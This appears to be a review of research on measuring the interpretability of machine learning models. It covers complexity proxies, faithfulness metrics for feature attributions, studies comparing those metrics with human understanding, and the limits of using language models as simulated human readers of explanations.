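An operation count is the only proxy on the list that applies to every kind of model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) tested it on decision trees, logistic regressions and neural networks with three hidden units. The study recruited 1,000 people online and analysed responses from the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each person worked with one model of each type, trained on artificial data with two, three or five features.

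Participants first calculated the model's output for one case, using a diagram for the tree and a worksheet that went through the arithmetic line by line for the other two models. They then saw the same case with one feature slightly changed and gave the new output, without space to redo the calculation. A guess would be right half the time on each question.

| Correct answers out of 930 | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
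|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| Changed case | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

Trees were clearly the easiest to simulate. Logistic regression beat the neural network on the changed case but not significantly on the original one, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar. People did no better than guessing on the changed case for the neural network.

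People took longer on all three tasks when the model required more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Operation count was less closely linked to the accuracy of their answers, which fell clearly as operations increased for trees but showed no visible trend within logistic regressions or neural networks. The operation counts of the regressions and networks did not overlap, so it is impossible to tell whether the networks were harder because of their operation counts or because of the type of model. Operation count predicts how long a calculation takes, which is unsurprising, and has some support as a measure of difficulty for trees, but the study does not show that 50 operations in a tree are as hard as 50 in a regression.

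The number of operations depends on which steps are counted. Slack and colleagues counted every step of the software, including looking up a value and checking whether a leaf had been reached. A path of five questions came to 17 operations and one of ten questions to 32, so the three comparisons in the balanced tree would count as 11. Their worksheet for logistic regression also asked people to turn the score into a probability and compare it with 0.5, although checking whether the score is above zero gives the same class with much less work.

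### Does the same proxy work for every dataset?

If one proxy captured what readers need, the models that score best on it should consistently be the ones people find easiest. Lage, Ross and colleagues tested this in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* (2018) with decision trees that classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and trees that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They first trained a large set of trees that all passed an accuracy threshold. They then timed how long machine learning researchers took to work out one tree's predictions, used the result to choose the next tree to test, and repeated this for ten rounds.

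The search selected trees with the fewest nodes and shortest paths on the mushroom data, and trees that used the fewest features on the income data. In simulations, the best tree by one proxy could rank far down by another. The human part of the study was small and covered only two datasets, so the match between dataset and proxy may not be stable. The results are still a reason not to assume that optimising a single count will produce a model people find interpretable. The paper also cites a case in which doctors preferred longer trees to shorter ones.

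### Features that mean something to the reader

A structural proxy gives the same score to two trees of the same shape, even if one uses age and weight and the other uses two liver enzymes. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a questionnaire to measure how understandable such features are. People rate each feature on eight or nine five-point items, which cover whether they understand the feature, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. The feature's score is the average of these ratings, so it reflects what people believe they understand, without a test of whether they are right.

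A pilot study, *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026), collected ratings from 54 people for two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on smoking. For each dataset, the researchers took the ten most predictive features and kept the five that people understood best. They compared models using these features with models using the five most predictive ones. With the better-understood features, the balanced accuracy of decision trees (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) was 73.1% rather than 74.6% for the phone company, and 75.6% rather than 76.1% for smoking. Both trees in each pair use five features, so counting features cannot distinguish them.

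Surprisingly, hearing in the left ear was rated the least understandable feature in the smoking data, although it is a familiar concept. The team suspects that the coding of the values confused people. A plain name is not enough if readers cannot tell what a value of 1 or 2 means.

In the follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether readers benefit. They trained random forests on five features and turned SHAP values into short texts about individual predictions. For predicting smoking, the most predictive set included creatinine and the liver enzyme GTP, while the understandable set used age and weight instead. Balanced accuracy was almost the same (75.4% and 75.5%).

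The researchers recruited 126 people and analysed 119. Sixty saw pairs of texts and chose the one they understood better. They picked the text with understandable features an estimated 64.5% of the time for the phone company and 71.5% for smoking. The other 59 rated texts one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50, and rated those with understandable features 1.0 and 0.1 points higher, respectively, with neither difference significant. Differences between raters accounted for 55% and 80% of the remaining variation, so the ratings depended much more on the reader than on the features mentioned. Both measures record opinions, and the texts explained a black box. The study makes it plausible that feature choice matters, with little loss of accuracy, but it does not show that anyone could predict or correct a model better as a result.

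### Curves that are smooth enough to read

Counting a GAM's features and noting the order of its interactions doesn't capture the shape of its curves. Two GAMs can use the same ten features, one with gentle slopes and the other with curves that jump up and down at every step. In *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024) asked 57 people to rate how much mental effort such curves required, on a scale from 1 to 9. All 57 had passed a test on reading line graphs, which 26 other recruits had failed. The 144 curves came from three kinds of GAM trained on real datasets, with the feature names removed.

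The best predictor of the average rating was the number of kinks, meaning the places where a curve turns from rising to falling or the reverse:

effort = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

The researchers applied the formula to three curves for the same feature, each from a different kind of GAM. The curves had 4, 6 and 50 kinks, and the formula gives efforts of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. Because of the logarithm, the first few kinks add the most effort, so reducing a curve from 6 kinks to 1 saves much more effort than reducing it from 50 to 45.

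The formula explains 86.4% of the variation in average ratings but predicts individual readers' judgments less well. When individuals chose the more demanding of two curves, the one they chose had more kinks 75% of the time, fewer 16% of the time and the same number in the rest. The number of segments between trend reversals explained 85.7% of the variation in ratings, so there is little evidence for preferring kinks as the measure. People also rated single curves without any context, while a reader of a real GAM has to combine many curves. Kinks are still a useful addition to a feature count, and a developer can count them automatically and adjust the training settings to get simpler curves.

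### A single ranking for every model type

Obster, Ciolacu and Humpe (2024), in *Balancing Predictive Performance and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, tried to place all models on one scale of interpretability so they could study whether less interpretable models predict daily bicycle traffic better in four cities. They first ranked the model types, such as linear models, support vector machines and neural networks, in an order taken from the literature. Within each type, they ranked models with fewer parameters as more interpretable.

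The first step always overrides the second, so if linear models rank above trees, a linear model with a thousand weights outranks a tree with a single question, the kind of comparison Lipton warned about. The result is also only an order, so it doesn't show whether two neighbouring models differ slightly or enormously, and adding another model to the comparison shifts the ranks of those after it.

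No readers took part in building or testing the scale. Obster and colleagues acknowledge that the order of model types is subjective and that the published rankings they drew on disagree. They also argue that the scale's association with predictive performance validates it. That association was modest for the interpretable models (a rank correlation of 0.36) and absent for the black boxes (−0.05). Even a strong association would not validate a measure of interpretability, because models with more parameters may fit traffic data better whether or not anyone can read them. The scale consistently applies an existing opinion about model types. Experiments like the one by Slack and colleagues could provide better evidence for the first step, but so far they cover only three types of small model, which people worked through with a diagram or a prepared worksheet.

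## Do computed faithfulness scores track human understanding?

Counts of leaves, conditions or kinks measure how hard a model is to read. They are of little use for evaluating a post hoc explanation, which can be short and clear but wrong about the black box. Researchers instead compute faithfulness scores for these explanations, usually assuming that a more faithful explanation helps people understand the model better.

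### Removing features and watching the prediction

Deletion, one of the most popular scores, evaluates a feature attribution for a single case. Software removes the features one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the probability the model still gives to its original class. The score is the average of these probabilities. Suppose a classifier initially gives its chosen class a probability of 0.9, and the software removes three features, once in the attribution's order and once in a random order.

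| Features removed | None | One | Two | Three | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation's order | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.66 |

The probability ends at 0.20 in both orders because the same three features are missing by then. It falls sooner in the explanation's order, so its mean is lower there, which counts as more faithful.

Insertion instead starts from an input with almost no information and restores the most important features first, so a higher mean is better. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (2025), Kares, Speith and colleagues blacken pixels for deletion and restore pixels to a blurred copy of the photo for insertion.

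A model needs a value for every feature, so "removing" one means replacing it. A photo of a bird with blacked-out patches resembles nothing in the training data, so the predicted probability may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing pixels did not matter. The choice of replacement also affects the result. The loan applicant with three late payments and an income of 40 thousand had a default probability of 0.475 under the logistic regression. Replacing the income with zero raises that to 0.67, while replacing it with an average income of, say, 50 thousand lowers it to 0.43. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) point out in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that the scores are also biased towards attribution methods that internally use the same replacement value as the metric.

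Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) deals with the strange inputs by retraining the model. Researchers remove the top-ranked features from every case, train a new model on what remains, and measure how much accuracy falls. Because the new model was trained without those features, a large drop suggests that they carried useful information. But the new model may rely on different features than the original did. If a lender's data contain both yearly and monthly income, the original model may rely entirely on yearly income, and a faithful attribution would rank it first. The retrained model would switch to monthly income and lose no accuracy. ROAR also takes a lot of computation, since every attribution method and every removal step needs its own training run.

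### Random weights, known answers and local fidelity

An easier check measures how similar two explanations of the same case are, one for the trained network and one for a copy with random weights. According to *xAI-CV* (2025), a method is unreliable if its heatmap stays the same when the weights are random. Some heatmaps look convincing for reasons unrelated to the model. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which certain heatmaps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using the classifier. The check can expose such methods, but passing it proves little, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would pass easily.

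Another approach is to measure how much the attribution overlaps with a known answer. In the pointing game, for example, a heatmap scores a hit if its brightest point lies inside the box that a person drew around the object. For text, *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) describes comparing attributions with people's sentiment ratings of individual words. These scores assume that the model uses the same evidence as a person. Colin and colleagues worked with a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. A perfectly faithful heatmap for that classifier would highlight the snow and miss the box around the animal.

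Researchers can avoid this assumption by planting a feature that the model has to use. In one experiment in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021), researchers gave reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and "a" in those labelled negative, so that only the articles could predict the label. The network got over 97% of the labels right, so it must have used the articles. People often read attention weights as an explanation, yet articles received only 8.6% of the network's total attention weight, little more than their 7.9% share of the words. Experiments with planted features rarely rule out every other way to predict the label. Baer, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that a model's high accuracy does not guarantee that it relies on the planted feature if it could reach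 that accuracy another way.

Local fidelity applies to explanations that can make predictions themselves, such as LIME's linear model. The software creates slightly altered copies of a case, runs both the black box and the linear model on them, and measures how closely the outputs agree, with more weight on the nearest copies. The score depends on the size of the neighbourhood, because a straight line will match almost any smooth curve over a short enough stretch. The altered copies can also be as unrealistic as the inputs that deletion creates. If two features rise and fall together in the sample, the linear model can reproduce the outputs while attributing them to the wrong feature.

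### How researchers organise the measures

Nauta and colleagues reviewed 361 papers from twelve leading conferences held between 2014 and 2020. Of these, 312 introduced a new explanation method, and one in three of those 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable.

The review proposes twelve properties of a good explanation, all beginning with "co". Six concern content:

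- correctness (is it true of the model?)
- completeness (how much of the model's behaviour does it cover?)
- consistency (do identical inputs get identical explanations?)
- continuity (do similar inputs get similar ones?)
- contrastivity (does it explain why the model did not give another output?)
- covariate complexity (do its features mean something to people?)

Compactness, composition and confidence concern the presentation. Context, coherence and controllability concern the user.

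The most useful distinction in this scheme is between correctness and coherence (agreement with what people already believe). When a heatmap highlights an odd part of a photo, someone who looks only at the heatmap cannot tell whether the model relies on the wrong part of the photo or the heatmap misrepresents a model that works well.

*Unifying VXAI*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in January 2026, covers more recent work. It combines the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and classifies them by the type of explanation, the context of the evaluation and the quality that the metric is meant to capture. The seven qualities are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency, so fidelity and plausibility are again separate.

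Metrics do not fit these categories neatly. Baer and colleagues note that deletion and similar scores mix correctness with compactness and completeness. The categories also describe only what a metric is supposed to measure. Experiments are needed to establish whether it distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

### Rebuilding the model from its explanation

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) proposed a more direct test of an explanation, which is to try to reconstruct the model's predictions from it. This should be possible if the explanation describes how the model uses its features.

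Some explanations consist of one curve per feature. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows the model's average prediction when one feature takes a given value and the others keep their observed values. To rebuild the prediction for a case, the software reads each curve at that case's feature value and adds the results to a constant, as in a generalized additive model (GAM).

Suppose a black box predicts an average default probability of 0.30. If three late payments add 0.20 and an income of 40 thousand subtracts 0.04, the rebuilt prediction is 0.46. The software does this for cases not used to build the explanation and compares the rebuilt predictions with the black box's. The score is R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for always predicting the average.

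LIME and SHAP produce separate attributions for each case, so the software combines them into a curve for each feature. It sorts the cases by that feature's value into 20 bins and averages the attributions within each bin. It fits only the constant to the black box, because a flexible learner could work out things that the explanation never contained, and the explanation would get credit for them.

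Selbæk and Hammer tested four explanation methods on 13 real datasets and four types of black box. SHAP scored 0.80, accumulated local effects 0.71, partial dependence (a related kind of curve) 0.70 and LIME 0.54. LIME's low score was mainly due to scale. It rose to 0.76 when the software could stretch or shrink each curve. SHAP's lead also depended on the data. When features are independent, the sum of the partial dependence curves is provably the best additive summary of a model, and SHAP did slightly worse than partial dependence on five artificial datasets with independent features. Additive explanations cannot convey interactions between features, so a low score may reflect the model rather than a poor explanation.

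Selbæk and Hammer also tested the metrics by damaging each explanation in four ways. Three added increasing amounts of random noise, and the fourth shuffled each curve's values. They then checked how often the intact explanation scored better than the damaged one on six metrics. Choosing at random would favor the intact explanation half the time.

| Metric | What it measures | Least noise | Shuffled curves | Average of all four |
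|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Match between the attributions and the change in output when averages replace random sets of features | 94% | 99.8% | 98% |
| Rebuilt predictor | R² against the black box | 93% | 99.5% | 97% |
| Max-sensitivity | Change in the explanation after a small change in the input | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Infidelity | Error in the output change that the attributions imply when noise alters the input | 76% | 35% | 74% |
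| Sparseness | Concentration of the attributions on few features | 37% | 29% | 35% |
| Complexity | Spread of the attributions over many features | 34% | 28% | 32% |

The new score did not differ significantly from the older faithfulness correlation. The shuffled explanation usually got a better infidelity score than the real one. Sparseness and complexity ranked explanations in the wrong order throughout, because noise tends to inflate a few features at random, which makes the attributions look more concentrated. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but benchmarks often report them next to scores that are.

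A metric can do well in this test without measuring faithfulness. Max-sensitivity ignores whether the explanation matches the model, and probably did well only because noisy curves are jagged. It would give a perfect score to a flat line that assigned every feature zero influence. The damage also affected the curves that the rebuilt predictor uses, so the comparison may favour that predictor. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that an explanation could spread its information over forty features, earn a high score and be useless to a reader.

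### Comparing scores with people's performance

Three studies have compared computed scores with what people do. All of them used photos and real attribution methods.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 online participants and tested six methods on three tasks. Each person saw 15 training images in three batches, with the classifier's predictions and, in most groups, heatmaps. After each batch, they predicted the classifier's output for seven new images without heatmaps, a form of forward simulation. Each person was in only one condition, which avoids the practice effects in Hase and Bansal's design.

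Heatmaps clearly helped with the biased husky classifier. After the third batch, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84% of its outputs correctly, compared with 63% for people who had seen no heatmaps. Several methods also helped with two families of leaves, but none helped with two species of fox that the classifier often confused. Colin and colleagues suspect that heatmaps show which parts of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there, which helps little when the highlighted parts of both species look alike.

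Deletion scores did not predict these results. They did not explain why heatmaps failed on the fox task, and on the other two tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores were among the least useful.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly. The researchers scored each heatmap by how well it overlapped with a box that a person had drawn around the object. For Grad-CAM on everyday photos, the correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22. For a second attribution method on everyday photos, and for both methods on photos of dog breeds, it was between −0.12 and 0.07.

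This result is weaker evidence about faithfulness than it may seem, because overlap with a human-drawn box measures plausibility. The heatmaps also barely affected accuracy on the everyday photos. People were right 72.6% of the time with Grad-CAM and 72.4% with only the classifier's confidence, so there was very little difference for a heatmap score to predict. Showing people three similar training images raised accuracy to 76.1%. People could also see the photo itself, and they often answered correctly even when the heatmap missed the object.

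Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, LIME and guided backpropagation, which mostly highlights edges, with seven metrics and a study of 166 participants who had degrees in information or communication technology. For each of 12 image classes, participants saw three photos with their heatmaps, then estimated how often the classifier was right about that class and predicted which of six more photos it would label correctly.

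| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics on which the method was best | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy | 18.1 points | 20.3 points | 21.3 points |
| Share of photos predicted wrongly | 37% | 39% | 40% |

Guided backpropagation scored best on the metrics, but Grad-CAM helped people most. The differences in the human results were small, and Grad-CAM's advantage over guided backpropagation was significant only for the accuracy estimates. Trust and satisfaction did not differ. Unnatural inputs might explain part of the disagreement, since blackening thin edges all over a photo may disrupt a network more than blackening one solid patch. The study did not test this explanation.

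Kares and colleagues also checked whether people's estimates were better for classes whose heatmaps scored better. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for two of the three methods. Better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME, although both scores are meant to measure the same property. Kares and colleagues made 21 such comparisons with only 12 classes and mention no correction for multiple testing, so individual results deserve little weight.

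None of these studies can isolate the effect of correctness. Grad-CAM produces smooth blobs, LIME cuts out whole segments and guided backpropagation draws outlines, so a more faithful heatmap also looks different. If people do better or worse with it, the cause could be its simplicity. The faithfulness scores also often differed only slightly, and each is only an estimate, subject to the problems of the method used to compute it. Participants could also rely on what they already knew about the objects in the photos.

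### Setting correctness directly

Baer and colleagues designed their experiment to avoid these problems. Earlier experiments had also varied correctness, but they compared correct explanations with plainly wrong ones and measured how well people performed a task with AI support rather than how well they understood the model.

The 200 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, saw artificial curves of 200 points. Each curve was a random walk with either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) added across 30 points at a random position. The random walk had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not find the added one by eye. Instead of training a model, the researchers presented these classes as an AI's decisions, so they knew the true explanation exactly.

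A heatmap on each curve highlighted the region that supposedly determined the class. It did not show whether to look for a peak or a valley, so the heatmap alone did not reveal the class. The researchers varied correctness by shifting the highlighted region sideways so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in all four groups. Participants predicted the AI's decision for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it, with the heatmaps visible throughout. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

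| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. The researchers found no detectable difference between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a drop of 10 points or more. They interpret this as a threshold between 100% and 70%. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7.

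The flat stretch at the bottom is weaker evidence for a threshold than it appears, because a steady decline that stops at chance would fit the four averages equally well. As the share of correct heatmaps dropped to 70%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points in one step and 8.1 in the next. People at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy had little room to fall further.

Participants were also split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, but many others stayed near chance. A faithful explanation therefore didn't guarantee understanding, even when the rule was as simple as telling a peak from a valley. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right. Lower correctness mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to use the heatmap.

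After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 23 accurate predictors in the fully correct group, 12 described the right rule, 9 described a wrong one, such as the overall trend, and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have learned the rule but been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to respond to the shape under the highlight without forming an idea of how the AI worked. Forward simulation and verbal explanation can therefore produce different results about whether the same person understands a model.

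People's ratings of their own understanding were even less informative. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the fully correct group. These ratings correlated with accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, and even then the correlation was weak to moderate (0.28 to 0.43).

This is the best evidence so far that faithfulness itself affects understanding, but it comes from one simple task. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it is unclear whether the 70% heatmaps were useless or drew people to the wrong place. The simulated AI was also always right. If a real model had learned a false pattern, a faithful explanation would show that pattern, and people might reject the explanation because the pattern is false.

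The result is also hard to apply to the scores researchers normally report. Baer and colleagues measured correctness as overlap with a known region, and nobody can convert a deletion score to that scale. Nor does anyone know whether LIME or SHAP would score closer to 95% or 60% for a real network. A developer who lowers a deletion score from 0.13 to 0.07 therefore cannot tell from the number alone whether any reader will understand the model better.

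## Can language models replace human participants?

A language model could read the explanations in a forward-simulation test instead of a person. The model receives examples of a classifier's behaviour, with or without explanations, and then predicts the classifier's outputs for new inputs. Researchers call this automated simulatability. It costs very little and, unlike deletion and other faithfulness metrics, scores an explanation by how well it helps a reader predict the classifier's outputs. It can replace a human study only if the language model uses the explanations, and uses them roughly as people would.

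### How ConSim works

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a large scale to concept-based explanations of text classifiers. The methods behind these explanations find directions in a network's internal activations, treat each direction as a concept, and describe it with the words that activate it most. One classifier in the study sorted short biographies into ten professions. One of its concepts, described by the words "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", counted towards the class "dentist".

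The language model that takes the test, called the simulator, receives one of five prompts. Two of them contain no explanations and serve as baselines.

| Prompt | Task and class names | Concepts for each class | 20 texts with the classifier's outputs | Concepts for each of those texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without examples | Yes | – | – | – |
| Concepts without examples | Yes | Yes | – | – |
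| Baseline with examples | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Concepts with examples | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Full explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simulator then predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 new texts, which never come with explanations. Its score is the share of its predictions that match the classifier's outputs. The classifier classifies half of the 40 texts correctly and the other half incorrectly, a control that Hase and Bansal also used with people.

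A language model can often sort biographies about as well as the classifier does, so it might ignore the explanations and classify the biographies itself. To prevent this, Poché and colleagues also ran every prompt with anonymised class names, such as "Class_0" for "Surgeon", so that the simulator had to work out what each label meant from the examples and explanations.

With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the team covered 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and prompt for about $7. Explanations made no detectable difference to scores when the class names were visible, but they clearly raised scores when the names were hidden, and the team could then rank the methods. Non-negative matrix factorization came first, and two other methods did worse than no explanation. Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced nearly the same ranking.

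Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which conclusions from simulated users tended to match those from human studies, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would rank these methods in the same order as the language models. Agreement among three language models does not show that they would, because all three models could be relying on the same shortcut.

### High scores without any explanation

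Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, repeated the experiment with new classifiers, six datasets and four newer simulators. They also added feature attributions and written rationales to the explanations tested. The concept methods ranked broadly as before, but their scores were much less meaningful than they had appeared.

On several datasets, simulators scored above 0.7 with only the task description and the class names. They had seen no examples of the classifier's outputs and therefore knew nothing about it. On balanced cases, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores only 0.5. Let a be the share of the classifier's correct outputs that the simulator matches, and b the share of its errors. The score is then

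(a + b) / 2

For a score of 0.7, a and b must add up to 1.4. Since a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 0.4, so the simulator gives the same wrong answer as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors. If it matches only 90% of the correct outputs, it must match half of the errors.

The balancing control fails here because it assumes that the simulator's mistakes are independent of the classifier's. Two systems trained on similar text probably misclassify many of the same cases. For example, both would label a surgeon's biography as a physician's if it mentioned only a hospital and its patients. A simulator can therefore match many of the classifier's errors by classifying the biographies itself, without predicting the classifier's behavior.

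Explanations added little to these scores. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the average by one to three points over the matching baseline. Attributions helped significantly with only one simulator, and rationales with none. The fourth simulator, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with most explanations than without them. On average, two prompts led to the same answer for 77% to 90% of texts, even when one contained only the task description.

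The content of the explanations hardly seemed to matter either. Two methods both averaged 0.712, although they explained a classifier that distinguished dentists, physicians and surgeons differently. One described the main concept for dentists with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and the other gave "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence against the class.

On IMDB film reviews, simulators given only the task description matched the true sentiment more than 90% of the time. But whatever the prompt, simulators matched the classifier on only about half of the reviews, so they were doing the task themselves instead of predicting the classifier. Telling simulators to reproduce another classifier's output, even when they disagreed with it, generally lowered scores. Explanations helped most when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the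 idea that simulators fall back on their own judgement when a task is easy. Poché and colleagues do not claim that simulators never use explanations, and they tested only models of up to 15 billion parameters with reasoning switched off. Stronger models might follow explanations better, but they would also be better at doing the task themselves.

### Hidden class names and label leakage

If the classes are anonymised, the simulator can't use their names directly, but it may still infer them from the explanations. If the explanation for Class_0 contains the words "surgeon", "surgery" and "surgical", the simulator can work out what the label stands for and go back to classifying the texts by itself.

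To measure the effect, Poché and colleagues added a baseline in which each "concept" is just the name of a class, with no information about how the classifier decides. When the class names were visible, this baseline scored only 0.002 above no explanation, but when they were hidden it scored 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best real method. Much of the apparent benefit of explanations in the anonymised test may therefore have come from revealing which class each label stood for. Anonymising the explanations as well would not fully solve the problem, because synonyms also reveal the class.

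Human users normally know the class names, so an explanation that only reveals those names is useless to them. In the original study, the biography classifier's second concept for dentists consisted of "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Anyone auditing the classifier would want to know that it associates Indian names and places with dentistry, but this concept could easily score lower on the anonymised test than the word "dentist".

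### Can a language model's account of itself help?

Language models can also explain their own answers in plain English. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that these explanations reflect genuine introspection. Several teams have instead asked whether the explanations help a reader predict what the model will do next.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models, several of them also among the 18, served as predictors. Each saw a question and the tested model's answer, then predicted its answer to a real case that differed in at most two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

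(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across the 18 models, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and closed 11% to 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. A rise from 70% to 80%, for example, would close a third of the gap. The share of the gap closed varied by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

To test whether explanations help only because they contain sensible reasoning about the task, Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The substitutes provided roughly 90% of the benefit. For the GPT-5 family, self-explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and substitutes closed 31.7%. The difference was significant for all five model families, ranging from 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers interpret it as evidence of self-knowledge, though it is a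 small part of the total benefit.

All five predictors were wrong after reading 5% to 15% of the explanations. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Some errors are unavoidable, because a model may answer the same question differently from run to run. For one model, even a perfect predictor could have closed only 78% of the gap.

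Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found even larger gains on questions about Wikipedia passages. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, step-by-step reasoning raised exact matches by 18 to 24 points, while justifications written after the answer raised them by 3 to 4.5. But the prompts printed in the paper included the questions and the model's first answer, not the passage, so an explanation that quoted the passage supplied facts the judge needed for the next question. Even a randomly chosen sentence from the passage raised the score by about 4.5 points. When the judge used one model's reasoning to predict other models' answers, the gain fell only from 24.0 to 18.2 points, so most of it came from information about the task.

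Step-by-step reasoning was also the most helpful with a second judge, DeepSeek-R1, but the size of other effects depended heavily on the judge. Showing the most influential sentence added 16.9 points with GPT-5-mini and 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1.

### People and model judges on the same questions

None of the experiments so far in this section included people. An earlier study with human participants, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), had less encouraging results. In it, 28 student volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. They saw one question with GPT-4's answer and predicted its answer to a variant, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation.

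Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With about 700 questions, a two-point difference could easily be due to chance, and no group repeated the task without explanations. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

The model judges appeared to benefit far more, with average gains of about 15 points for GPT-4.1 and 31 for the weaker GPT-3.5. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, because people had to answer every question, while the judges could decline to guess and were marked wrong when they did. The figures below are for GPT-4.1 with GPT-4's step-by-step explanations, on variants GPT-4 wrote.

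| GPT-4.1 as judge | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it answered | 76.8% | 91.9% |
| Correct among those it answered | 86.0% | 88.1% |
| Correct among all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% |

The 15-point gain came mostly from the judge answering more questions. If it had guessed by coin toss on the questions it left unanswered, its accuracy would have risen from about 78% to 85%, or 7 points.

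The language models and the human participants also often disagreed on individual questions. GPT-3.5 gave the same yes-or-no prediction as the participants 60% of the time without explanations and 59% with them. Coin tosses would agree about half the time. GPT-4.1, the stronger model, did not agree with the participants more often, averaging about 57% across the seven types of variant both with and without explanations.

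### What an automated score can show

Researchers nevertheless continue to use simulators as a stand-in for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), for instance, uses a simulator's score to approximate how useful explanations are to humans. Poché and colleagues recommend several controls that would make such scores easier to interpret:

- Include more of the classifier's errors in the test. If 80% of the cases are errors, a simulator that always gives the true answer scores 0.2. One that also shares 40% of the errors scores 0.52 instead of 0.7, which leaves more room for explanations to help.
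- Add a label-leakage baseline whenever class names are hidden. A method that cannot beat it has not shown that it explains anything beyond the labels.
- Use several simulators, favour the more capable ones and report each separately, since Llama-3.1-8B reversed the result of the other three.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot solve from prior knowledge, and repeat the test on enough samples to report the size of an effect reliably.

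The self-explanation studies also suggest giving judges an explanation borrowed from another model, to show how much of a gain comes from general information about the task. They also suggest requiring every judge to answer, so that the results are comparable with those from people.

A gain that remains after these controls shows that an explanation contains information about the classifier that some reader can use. An explanation must contain such information to help people. A score near the baseline is harder to interpret, since the simulator may have failed to use a good explanation.

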